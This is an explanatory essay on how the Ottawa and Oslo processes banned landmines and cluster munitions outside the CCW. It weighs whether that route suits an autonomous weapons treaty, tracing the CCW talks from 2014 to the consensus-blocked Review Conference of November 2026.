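# The Ottawa and Oslo processes as models for an autonomous weapons treaty

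## How were landmines and cluster munitions banned outside the CCW?

The Ottawa and Oslo processes were treaty negotiations that willing governments ran outside any standing United Nations forum. The Ottawa process, which Canada began in 1996, produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The Oslo process, which Norway announced in November 2006, produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. In both cases, governments had first tried and failed to agree on a ban within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty through which states restrict particular weapons. Since 2014, CCW states have been discussing autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. After nine years of those talks, Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urged states to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, following the Ottawa and Oslo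 model.

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 states parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' membership list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The main treaty contains only general provisions. The restrictions are in five protocols, each covering one type of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and is bound only by those it accepts. Any party may propose a new protocol, but the parties decide by consensus, which a UN legal opinion quoted by Human Rights Watch defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A government can therefore let a text it dislikes pass by not objecting, but a single objection blocks a text even if every other government wants it.

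### The landmine campaign and the CCW review of 1995–96

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes near them, and can still do so years after the soldiers who laid them have left. The CCW's original mines protocol restricted how armies could use these mines but did not ban them. In 1991 Bobby Muller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Thomas Gebauer of the German charity Medico International discussed a joint campaign for a complete ban. Muller hired Jody Williams, an activist from Vermont, to organise it. John English, a former Canadian member of parliament, recounts this in a history for UNODA (2019). In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), with Williams as its coordinator. They wanted to end the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the mines, and to increase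 funding for clearance and for victims.

According to English, the ICBL attributes its success to focusing on one weapon, keeping its member groups loosely connected, and using email, then a new tool, to plan jointly with campaigners in mine-affected countries. The campaign also had to answer military objections. Retired American officers helped by publicly questioning the mines' military value. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had access to defence ministries that campaigners lacked, brought officers, diplomats and activists together at its seminars. In 1994 the ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called for a worldwide ban. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995.

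CCW states met in Vienna in September and October 1995 to revise the mines protocol. Campaigners brought petitions with 1.7 million signatures. The talks ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol. According to UNODA's summary, the protocol prohibits anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, and it allows mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. It banned no other anti-personnel mines. It also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the ICRC feared that a government could evade the rules by claiming that an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other primary purpose.

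Opinions of the amended protocol differ even among people who wanted a ban. Williams, in a foreword to the UNODA history, reports a view that the review had weakened the CCW. Maslen and Herby (1998), two lawyers on the ICRC's delegation to the later negotiations, were more positive. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, they wrote that states had widely welcomed some of the changes, and they regarded the protocol as the minimum standard for countries that went on using mines. But by then more than 40 states favoured a total ban, which they could not get by consensus.

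### The Ottawa process

On the day the review closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states, which took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. To take part fully, a state had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations. Maslen and Herby list 50 full participants and 24 observers, and according to English nearly all the observers opposed a ban. Human Rights Watch therefore overstates the support when it describes the meeting as a gathering of 75 pro-ban states.

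In the closing session, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised almost everyone by inviting all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Williams recalls him adding that Canada would sign even if only one other country did. French and American diplomats were dismayed, and Axworthy later admitted that most governments would have preferred to keep working through the established institutions in Geneva. These included the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms treaties, which also works by consensus.

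A core group of governments then took charge. *Ottawa Process*, a page on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official site, lists them as Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. The process ran outside the UN's negotiating bodies, but the General Assembly encouraged it. On 10 December 1996 the Assembly voted by 155 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a binding agreement as soon as possible.

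Three preparatory meetings followed in 1997. According to Maslen and Herby, 111 governments discussed the Austrian draft in Vienna in February, and 121 met in Bonn in April to debate verification. Germany wanted a system like those in arms control treaties, while others, notably Mexico, thought a humanitarian treaty needed little or no verification. The ICRC advised securing the prohibition first, since states had largely respected earlier bans that had no inspection clauses. The eventual compromise relied on annual self-reporting by states, with fact-finding missions in cases of doubt.

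The third meeting was held in Brussels from 24 to 27 June. Of the 156 states that attended, 97 signed the Brussels Declaration, which supported a comprehensive ban treaty to be signed in Ottawa by the end of the year. Only states that had formally supported the declaration could take part and vote in the final negotiations, while others could only observe.

Meanwhile, the ICBL lobbied governments individually. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998) records that it wrote a complete draft treaty and circulated it to governments in January 1997. In February it held its own conference in Mozambique, where mine victims testified and most African states endorsed a ban. In Australia, where the foreign and defence ministries were hostile, Canadian diplomats quietly encouraged local campaigners to lobby their government. Publicity around Diana, Princess of Wales, also helped the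 campaign. She had walked through an Angolan minefield in front of cameras in January, and the pictures were widely shown again after her death on 31 August, the day before the final negotiations opened.

The diplomatic conference opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997, chaired by Jacob Selebi of South Africa. Jo-Anne Velin, who reported on it for the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, counted 90 participating states and 32 observers (*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, 1997). The hosts had modelled the rules on those for the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions. Delegates were to seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority where they could not reach it. The delegates never voted. One participant told Velin that the chair's task was to judge where most of the views lay, which is much easier than finding a text to which nobody objects.

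The practical effect of this rule became clear when the United States, which had announced only on 18 August that it would take part, asked for exceptions. It wanted to keep its mines in Korea, to have a long deferral period, and to exempt a weapon that scatters anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, so that the anti-personnel mines stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. The draft already permitted anti-tank mines fitted with "anti-handling devices", which explode when someone tampers with the mine. American negotiators proposed counting an anti-personnel mine near an anti-tank mine as such a device. One negotiator told Velin this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

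Some governments, including those of Australia, Germany and Spain, would have accepted parts of the American package, but the African states would not. They made up about a third of the participants, enough to block a two-thirds majority for any concession, and several were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported that delegates were also reluctant to exempt an expensive weapon made mainly by the United States while banning the cheap ones that poor countries could make themselves. In informal conversations, delegates also doubted that concessions would achieve much, because China and Russia would stay out anyway. The United States withdrew on the last working day, before a vote it was going to lose.

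President Bill Clinton explained the decision on 17 September in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). He named two unmet conditions, a transition period and the protection of American anti-tank systems, and complained that the treaty explicitly allowed other countries' anti-tank systems. The complaint had some basis, because the treaty exempted anti-handling devices. Clinton said the American request for a transition period had lacked support, but Maslen and Herby write that delegates considered a deferral for all states and dropped the idea once the United States indicated that a deferral would not be enough for it to join early.

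The remaining 89 states adopted the treaty on 18 September. Its members may never use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined ground within ten, though a badly affected country can ask for more time to clear. They may keep a small number of mines to train deminers. The treaty does not allow reservations. By the UN's count, 122 governments signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997 (Maslen and Herby say 121), fourteen months after Axworthy's challenge. Williams and the ICBL received the Nobel Peace Prize a week later. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification.

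### The Oslo process

A cluster munition is a large weapon that opens to release dozens or hundreds of small ones over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on landing and remain dangerous, much as mines do. In 2003 CCW states adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons, but it did not limit the use or production of cluster munitions. Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 made the issue more urgent.

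The CCW's parties held their next Review Conference, where they set future work, from 7 to 17 November 2006. The UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) recounts that the UN Secretary-General asked them for rules to reduce and eventually eliminate the harm from cluster munitions, and that several states proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Others objected, so the parties agreed only to a meeting of experts to consider how existing law applied. On the last day, Norway announced that it would hold its own conference to start work on a ban.

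Norway invited the states that had shown they were willing to develop a binding instrument. On 23 February 2007, in Oslo, 46 of them endorsed a declaration that committed them to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", a phrase that left open which weapons the ban would cover. In the Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Oslo Declaration* (2007), the states also agreed to keep addressing the problem "in all relevant fora", without renouncing the CCW, where talks on cluster munitions continued in parallel until they collapsed in 2011.

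Attendance rose quickly. The figures below come from the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law, except the number of states present in Wellington, which comes from Disarmament Insight's blog post *From Welly to Dublin* (2008), written as that meeting closed.

| Meeting | Date | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 22–23 February 2007 | 46 endorsed the declaration | Shared goal and deadline |
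| Lima | 23–25 May 2007 | 67 took part | Debate on a first text |
| Vienna | 5–7 December 2007 | 138 took part | Debate on a revised text |
| Wellington | 18–22 February 2008 | 122 took part, 82 adopted the declaration | Draft convention sent to Dublin |
| Dublin | 19–30 May 2008 | 107 took part | Treaty adopted |
| Oslo | 3–4 December 2008 | 94 signed | Treaty open to ratification |

A core group again controlled the drafting, this time Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Its control mattered most in Wellington, where it left the draft untouched and put all proposed amendments into a separate compendium. In many UN negotiations, delegates instead insert rival wordings into the text in square brackets, which can take years to remove. Governments that wanted a weaker treaty could still argue for one in Dublin, but they had to argue against a draft without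 bracketed alternatives.

States also had to subscribe to the Wellington Declaration before they could negotiate in Dublin. Since 107 states negotiated there, more must have subscribed in the three months between the two meetings. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, all major users or producers of cluster munitions according to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, shunned the process.

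The Dublin conference copied the 1997 rule that a two-thirds majority could decide matters of substance. Human Rights Watch notes that the conference president, the Irish ambassador Daithí Ó Ceallaigh, could have put the whole treaty to a vote, but again no vote was needed. On 28 May he presented a consolidated draft, which the delegations agreed to the same day, and on 30 May all 107 states adopted it by acclamation. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions and gives members eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land. It entered into force on 1 August 2010, after thirty ratifications.

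### What the two processes shared

Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard lecturer and Human Rights Watch researcher, picked out four features of the Oslo process in Just Security (2023): a goal accepted in advance, a deadline, the possibility of a vote, and the inclusion of civil society and survivors. The Ottawa process had all four too. Docherty's organisation campaigned for both treaties and wants a third, so it has reason to credit a procedure that others could copy. Maslen and Herby, writing a few months after the signing in Ottawa, gave more weight to political will, Selebi's chairmanship and the press attention that followed Diana's death. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed.

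Accepting the goal in advance removed the question of whether to negotiate a ban, which had defeated both CCW attempts. This kept out some opponents, but not all. The United States was a full participant in Oslo in 1997 while seeking exceptions that most delegations thought would severely weaken the treaty. Venezuela, also a full participant, wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened. Because outright opponents of a ban were among the participants, the voting rule had to keep them from blocking or weakening the treaty.

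That rule was less novel than it looked to disarmament diplomats. States had traditionally adopted treaties on the laws of war without requiring consensus, and Maslen and Herby welcomed the Ottawa process as a return to that practice. The deadlines were more unusual. Axworthy gave governments about fourteen months to conclude a treaty, and the Oslo Declaration gave them twenty-two. Both times, a foreign ministry had staked its reputation on a signing ceremony before anyone knew which states would attend.

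Campaigners had substantial but limited access to both negotiations. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included a campaigner in their delegations to the landmine negotiations in Oslo in 1997. Some of these campaigners negotiated the article on international assistance on their governments' behalf, which Velin called extremely unusual in arms control. The ICBL had only observer status, but it won a clause on helping survivors back into social and economic life. In Dublin, members of the Cluster Munition Coalition, the ICBL's counterpart, spoke in plenary sessions and working groups, although they could not formally propose wording or adopt the text. Dozens of people injured by mines or cluster munitions took part in the Oslo process as "ban advocates", and diplomats who wanted an exception had to ask for it in front of them.

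## Who proposed the same route for autonomous weapons in 2014 to 2016, and who objected?

Veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns helped start the campaign against autonomous weapons. Jody Williams co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose members call autonomous weapon systems "killer robots". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had worked under Williams on landmines, coordinated the campaign. Steve Goose, the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, argued for a ban at meetings of scientists and military lawyers.

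The campaign launched in April 2013, and Human Rights Watch (2015) named the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as models for it. Unlike the landmine and cluster munition treaties, the ban on blinding lasers was negotiated within the CCW, whose states adopted it as a protocol in 1995, before any army had fielded the weapons. Campaigners could therefore cite successes both inside and outside the CCW, and until 2016 they mostly asked for a CCW protocol.

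### Three meetings without power to negotiate

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council. Six governments, including France, Pakistan and the United States, replied that the subject belonged in the CCW. On 15 November CCW states agreed to take it up. Wareham (2014) pointed out in *Report on Activities* that any one state could have blocked the decision.

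Under the limited mandate, a chairperson would convene an informal meeting of experts to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" in this area and then write a report on his own responsibility. States renewed it twice with little change. The only addition, which UNODA reproduces, was that the 2016 meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference that December.

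The table uses Wareham's counts. Its last column includes states that had called for a ban earlier but did not repeat the call at that meeting.

| Meeting in Geneva | Chair | States attending | Called for a ban there | Supporters of a ban to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, France | 87 | 5 | 5 |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino, Germany | 90 | 7 | 8 |
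| 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino, Germany | 94 | 10 | 14 |

The first five states to call for a ban were Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them in 2015, Zimbabwe between the second and third meetings, and Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua in April 2016. Simon-Michel's report on the first meeting listed a ban as one option, alongside information exchange, best practices and a moratorium on research. He wrote that most delegations thought it was too early to say where the discussions would lead.

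### What campaigners said about leaving

The week after the 2013 decision, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that campaigners "may simply take their cause elsewhere" if the 2014 meeting disappointed them. She recalled that campaigners had abandoned the CCW for the Ottawa and Oslo processes when obstruction in the CCW threatened to produce weak rules. The campaign's delegation list for the 2014 meeting includes Carpenter as a consultant to Article 36, one of its member groups.

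The campaign's leaders were more patient in public. On 15 April 2015, during the second meeting, Williams (2015), in *Killer robots are not "inevitable"*, called the claim that formal talks were "premature" a diversionary tactic, but she also wrote that the CCW could still act as it had on blinding lasers. The campaign next wanted a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal CCW body with translated documents and an expectation of some concrete result. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, set out a plan for the GGE to do the preparatory work and for the Review Conference of December 2016 to authorise negotiations on a sixth protocol.

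By the autumn the campaigners were making the same request more sharply. On 20 October 2015, Williams (2015) said in *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate* that more unfocused, informal discussion would produce nothing meaningful, and she asked for a stronger CCW mandate. On 13 November, Wareham (2015) urged governments to do more than tread water in *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, CCW Annual Meeting*. That day the governments agreed to another week of informal talks. Britain also objected to the campaigners' presence at a consultation on the subject, and the chair asked them to leave, although no other state had supported the objection. In *More talks in 2016 but little ambition*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the further talks but complained of the CCW's usual "go slow and aim low" approach.

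The campaign did not openly raise the possibility of leaving the CCW until 2016. Topol (2016) sat behind Wareham at the April meeting and described it in *Attack of the Killer Robots*, a BuzzFeed News feature published on 26 August. Topol reported that the campaign was threatening to take the process "outside" if states refused to move towards a GGE, either to the UN Human Rights Council or to a treaty that willing states would write elsewhere.

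Williams made the fullest case for negotiating outside the UN in an interview published on 18 April 2016. She told Mitra (2016), in *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*, that the landmine and cluster munition bans had succeeded because governments negotiated them outside the UN. In the CCW, she said, "consensus really means dictatorship by one". She described a treaty as only a contract, which governments could negotiate in her living room if her house were big enough. She said the move to Ottawa had horrified opponents of the landmine ban because they lost control of the outcome. But she offered no such plan for autonomous weapons. She said "I don't know what we will do" if states could not agree on a GGE and merely held another year of informal talks.

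Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, stated the position more formally on 27 June. The campaign supported a GGE, "but not at any cost". If the Review Conference failed to continue the work "in a substantial way", one route to a ban would be to start deliberations in another forum, and a footnote cited Ottawa and Oslo as precedents. This was a conditional threat, and states could meet the condition by agreeing to more serious talks, without agreeing to negotiate anything.

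Williams made her better-known prediction after 2016, so it doesn't belong to the 2014 to 2016 debate. In *PART II: Killer Robots*, an article for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, she wrote that unless the CCW dramatically changed course, governments would end up negotiating the treaty outside the UN. She mentions a European Parliament decision of April 2019, so she was writing more than two years after states created the GGE.

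### The case for keeping the subject in the CCW

Most governments that expressed a view on the forum favoured the CCW, often without giving a reason. At the May 2014 meeting, Britain called it the "right place" for the discussion, Italy the "most appropriate framework" and Spain the "appropriate forum". Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, told delegates that "there can be no better forum". In November, the *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2014) backed further talks in the CCW and welcomed the level of participation in May. No state had yet proposed moving the talks elsewhere, which may be why these governments said so little about the CCW's merits.

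One merit of the CCW was its membership. Its 123 parties in April 2016 included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and China, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United States each sent more than six delegates to its meeting that month. India came close to making this argument in 2014, when it observed that some countries involved in developing the weapons were also active supporters of the CCW, but it said only that this "leads to interesting questions". The states whose restraint matters most took part in the talks, but each could also block a text.

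Russia added that the CCW allowed states to weigh humanitarian concerns against military ones. At the CCW's 2014 meeting, a French lieutenant colonel and a professor from the US Naval Academy spoke on military operations, and several international lawyers disagreed about whether existing law was adequate. But such expertise was also available outside the CCW. Two months earlier, the ICRC had held its own meeting on the same questions with 21 governments and 13 independent experts.

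The most influential argument was that nobody yet knew what a treaty would cover. The United States said in 2014 that it would be "imprudent if not impossible" to define the weapons at that stage. Spain thought it premature to propose even a moratorium before states had agreed on its scope, and Russia saw "no need to hurry". South Korea said in 2015 that common understandings had to come before any ban. In April 2016 Russia accepted the recommendation to consider a Group of Governmental Experts but still called more formal discussions premature, because delegations held "divergent and conflicting positions" on what they were discussing.

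Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had helped write the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, gave Topol an example of the difficulty. If an operator sees Osama bin Laden and releases a weapon to chase him, the human is plainly in control. But the operator might instead send the weapon into a building bin Laden has entered, without knowing who else is inside, or tell it to search a city for him, knowing only that he is somewhere there. Scharre could not say at what point the operator no longer knows the circumstances of the attack. He agreed with Williams that the CCW had "basically zero chance" of adopting a binding ban, but he thought the talks were worthwhile because governments needed to work out together how much autonomy they wanted in weapons.

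Williams regarded the demand for a definition as a delaying tactic. She told Mitra that negotiators never settle the final definition of a weapon until the end. The Oslo process supports her, since states there committed to a ban before deciding which cluster munitions it would cover. But armies had already used cluster munitions, and doctors and deminers had seen their effects. At the 2016 meeting, at least sixteen states, including some that wanted a ban, said that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The argument for more discussion was therefore stronger than it had been for cluster munitions, but it did not follow that the discussion had to take place under a consensus rule.

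In 2014, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand said they wanted to use other forums alongside the CCW. Brazil had the Human Rights Council in mind. China asked in 2015 whether the CCW was the only possible forum, noting how few developing countries were present. Mexico went furthest, saying when it endorsed a ban in April 2016 that negotiations "should not necessarily be done through CCW". Other supporters of a ban were content with the CCW. Ecuador and Pakistan asked for a new protocol, and Pakistan, which had stayed away from the Oslo process, called the CCW "well-suited" to the task.

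### Why the campaign stayed after December 2016

The April 2016 meeting recommended that the Review Conference consider a GGE to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Wareham called the text unambitious but told Topol that the CCW was "the process that we have got right now" and that the campaign had to stick with it. She said trouble would come if states later refused to begin negotiating. According to the statement published by Human Rights Watch (2016), she endorsed the GGE at a preparatory meeting on 2 September and pressed for it to have as much time as possible. Many delegations had supported six weeks of talks spread over 2017 and 2018.

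The Review Conference met from 12 to 16 December and created the GGE, giving it ten days in 2017. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Moving forward in 2016*, called this its most significant development of the year. The conference had not failed by the test Wareham set in June. The GGE had less time and a vaguer purpose than the campaign wanted, but it was the formal body the campaign had requested since 2014. Because this was its main request, the campaign had little reason to denounce the CCW.

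That explains the campaign's mood better than it explains why this campaign differed from the earlier ones. In November 2006 CCW states had also offered further expert talks, on cluster munitions, and Norway announced its own conference anyway. No government did the same in 2016. Campaigners can demand an independent process, but they need a state to invite the others and pay for the meetings. Wareham told Topol in April that the supporters of a ban were "mostly developing countries and the Holy See", and that "what we need is a Western country".

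Only two of the fourteen states on her list, Mexico and the Holy See, had belonged to the core group of either earlier process. Canada, which had begun the Ottawa process, said in 2014 that existing law was sufficient for the time being. The Netherlands, another member of the landmine core group, rejected a moratorium in 2016. Norway had raised doubts about the weapons without calling for a ban. The list was also short compared with the earlier processes, each of which had started with more than 40 states in favour of a ban.

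Carpenter returned to the question after the next Review Conference, in December 2021, had again agreed on little more than further talks. In *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared*, published in World Politics Review, she treated the years in Geneva as useful preparation. She argued that campaigners went to the CCW to find allies and learn the opposing arguments, not to convert the states that would block a treaty, and that it was the best place for this because diplomats who work on inhumane weapons gather there. A visible failure, in her view, then helps persuade hesitant governments that they must go elsewhere and embarrasses the governments that caused it. She judged that if the goal was "to give the CCW a chance to fail", the campaigners had achieved it.

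The recruiting part of this account fits the record. Support for a ban grew from five states to fourteen in two years, and the number of states that had spoken publicly about the subject rose from 44 in 2013 to 67. Williams made a similar point to Mitra in 2016, saying that even if the talks did not lead to what the campaign wanted, "countries are being organized".

Carpenter's further claim, that campaigners had "always hoped" to move to a friendlier forum, is harder to support. They spent 2015 asking for a sixth CCW protocol, and their reports treated a CCW ban as possible. Their public statements are imperfect evidence, since a campaign that said it was waiting for the CCW to fail would no longer have been welcome there. Still, the simpler reading is that they would have accepted a treaty from either forum but lacked the means to start a process outside the CCW.

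Carpenter was surprised that the break had not come after 2016, and offered three reasons. The first, the Covid-19 pandemic, cannot explain the decision because it began more than three years later. The other two do apply to 2016. Campaigners disagreed about whether the weapons were wrong because they endangered civilians or because a machine would be killing a person. They also had no casualties to point to. During the April 2016 meeting, Wareham learned that an Israeli-made Harop, a drone that normally hunts radars and has an autonomous mode, had hit a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh, killing seven people. Nobody knew which mode the operators had used, and Wareham was careful to tell Topol, "We're not saying it's a killer robot." Landmine campaigners had built a pyramid of shoes outside the UN to represent people who had already lost legs, but a foreign minister who took on Axworthy's role in 2016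 would have had to act on behalf of future victims.

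## Can the CCW's consensus rule produce a binding treaty?

CCW states have adopted binding protocols by consensus before. They banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 and agreed on rules for clearing unexploded weapons in 2003, but they have not adopted a protocol since. On 21 November 2026, twelve years after the first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, a Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a protocol on them.

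### Where the rule comes from

Under Article 8 of the convention, the UN must convene a conference on a proposed protocol if a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen of them, agree. The conference may then adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". The article does not mention consensus, but states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980 and have adopted every later protocol that way. Any party can therefore block a protocol's adoption, as much because of this practice as because of the text. Once adopted, a protocol needs only twenty states to accept it, and it takes effect six months after they have done so.

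Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Unlike the Ottawa and Oslo negotiators, CCW states cannot fall back on a two-thirds vote, even in procedural disputes.

One state can therefore object at several points. It can refuse a mandate to negotiate, or accept the mandate and then refuse the agenda of a meeting held under it. If the meeting takes place, the state can withhold agreement from the final report until the others remove what it dislikes. The state risks little by objecting, and even a government that never intended to join a protocol can stop the others from adopting one for themselves.

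On 12 and 13 November 2026, Russia used the consensus rule to obstruct the CCW states' annual meetings on mines and on explosive remnants of war. Løvold reports that Russia would accept the agenda, rules of procedure and timetable only if the other states restricted when observer organisations could speak. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda, so the states could not formally begin their planned reviews.

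### Two tests of the rule

The blinding lasers protocol is the best evidence that consensus can produce a ban. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in the 1980s, and the ICRC held expert meetings on the injuries such weapons would cause. The United States, which was developing battlefield lasers, resisted a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. CCW states adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October, at the same session where they failed to agree on landmines.

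The protocol prohibits only the use and transfer, not the production, of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if this sometimes blinds someone. The major powers had not yet fielded the weapon they gave up, and they could keep the lasers they relied on. The main opponent had already changed its policy when the protocol was adopted without a vote, so the consensus rule did not force a reluctant power to accept the ban.

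A ban on autonomous weapons would require more of states. The disputed feature is a way of selecting and attacking targets, which armies can add to many kinds of weapon, and several of the states that would have to agree are already investing in it. The precedent would apply more closely to a protocol on a small class of autonomous weapons that no major power wanted.

The CCW negotiations on cluster munitions ended in November 2011 without a protocol. Three years after the Oslo process had produced its ban, CCW states considered a weaker protocol that the United States strongly supported. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep using many newer ones, some for a transitional period of up to twelve years. Its supporters argued that it would remove millions of old munitions from the stockpiles of countries that would never join the Oslo treaty. On the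 last day, about fifty states, most of them committed to that treaty, said they could not accept the text. They feared it would legitimize weapons they had outlawed.

The consensus rule protects any state that prefers no agreement to the one on offer, not only the major powers. In 2011 the Oslo states used the veto because they wanted stricter law, and they could refuse the weaker text because they already had a treaty. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have none, so a weak text is harder for them to turn down.

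### Nine years in the Group of Governmental Experts

The GGE that states created in 2016 first met in November 2017, for five days instead of the planned ten because funds were short. A year later, the annual CCW meeting ran until 11:55 p.m. before states agreed to continue the talks. In a press release that the Future of Life Institute republished as *Handful of Countries* (2018), the campaign complained that the talks would have no clear objective and even less time than before. In 2019, states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

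The Review Conference of December 2021 was the first real test of whether the group could move on to negotiations, and it did not agree to do so. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that Austria and New Zealand were among the states that wanted a ban, while Russia and the United States rejected any binding agreement and offered a "code of conduct". Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners now thought a separate process might be necessary and compared the situation with the one that led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

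In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more concrete task of working out, by consensus, the "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed the United States and Russia to take part without conceding that the instrument would be a treaty. The Dutch chair then drew up a "rolling text", a draft revised after each round of comments. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the group's elements, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

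The group agreed on its set of elements that month, after American and Russian representatives got several safeguards removed, including provisions on ethics and oversight. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarizes the Washington Post's report of the removals, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The GGE had shown that consensus could produce a shared text on autonomous weapons, but it had also given every state a chance to remove passages it disliked.

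### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the GGE negotiate a sixth protocol. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then circulated a slower version that set aside 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

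NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. Russia also preferred discussions to negotiations, but it first wanted to limit when observers could speak. It wanted to confine them all to a single slot at the end of the day and to have the slot cut off if any state complained that a speaker had been "politicised". The European Union, an observer at CCW meetings since the 1995 review, had in recent years used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

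This isolated Russia even from states that shared its dislike of a treaty. The United States, Britain and Panama objected to the conditions. Germany said they would undermine the conference president's powers, and Ireland called them "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave Deen (2026) a less one-sided account in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. He said many delegations had come to see the EU as disruptive and hypocritical because it spoke so often about Ukraine and so little about Gaza.

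The conference opened on Monday 16 November without an agenda and, according to Rauf, never formally adopted one or any rules of procedure. Delegates spent the week in informal sessions. A clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count of supporters at the midpoint.

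The fullest account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. The successive wordings in the table come from this account. The meeting was closed, and the account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
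| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", all in square brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
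| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

By 2:00 the majority had already given up the promise of a binding result. Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Because the decision required consensus, the other delegations could not outvote Russia and had to find wording that its delegation could accept under those instructions before the meeting ended.

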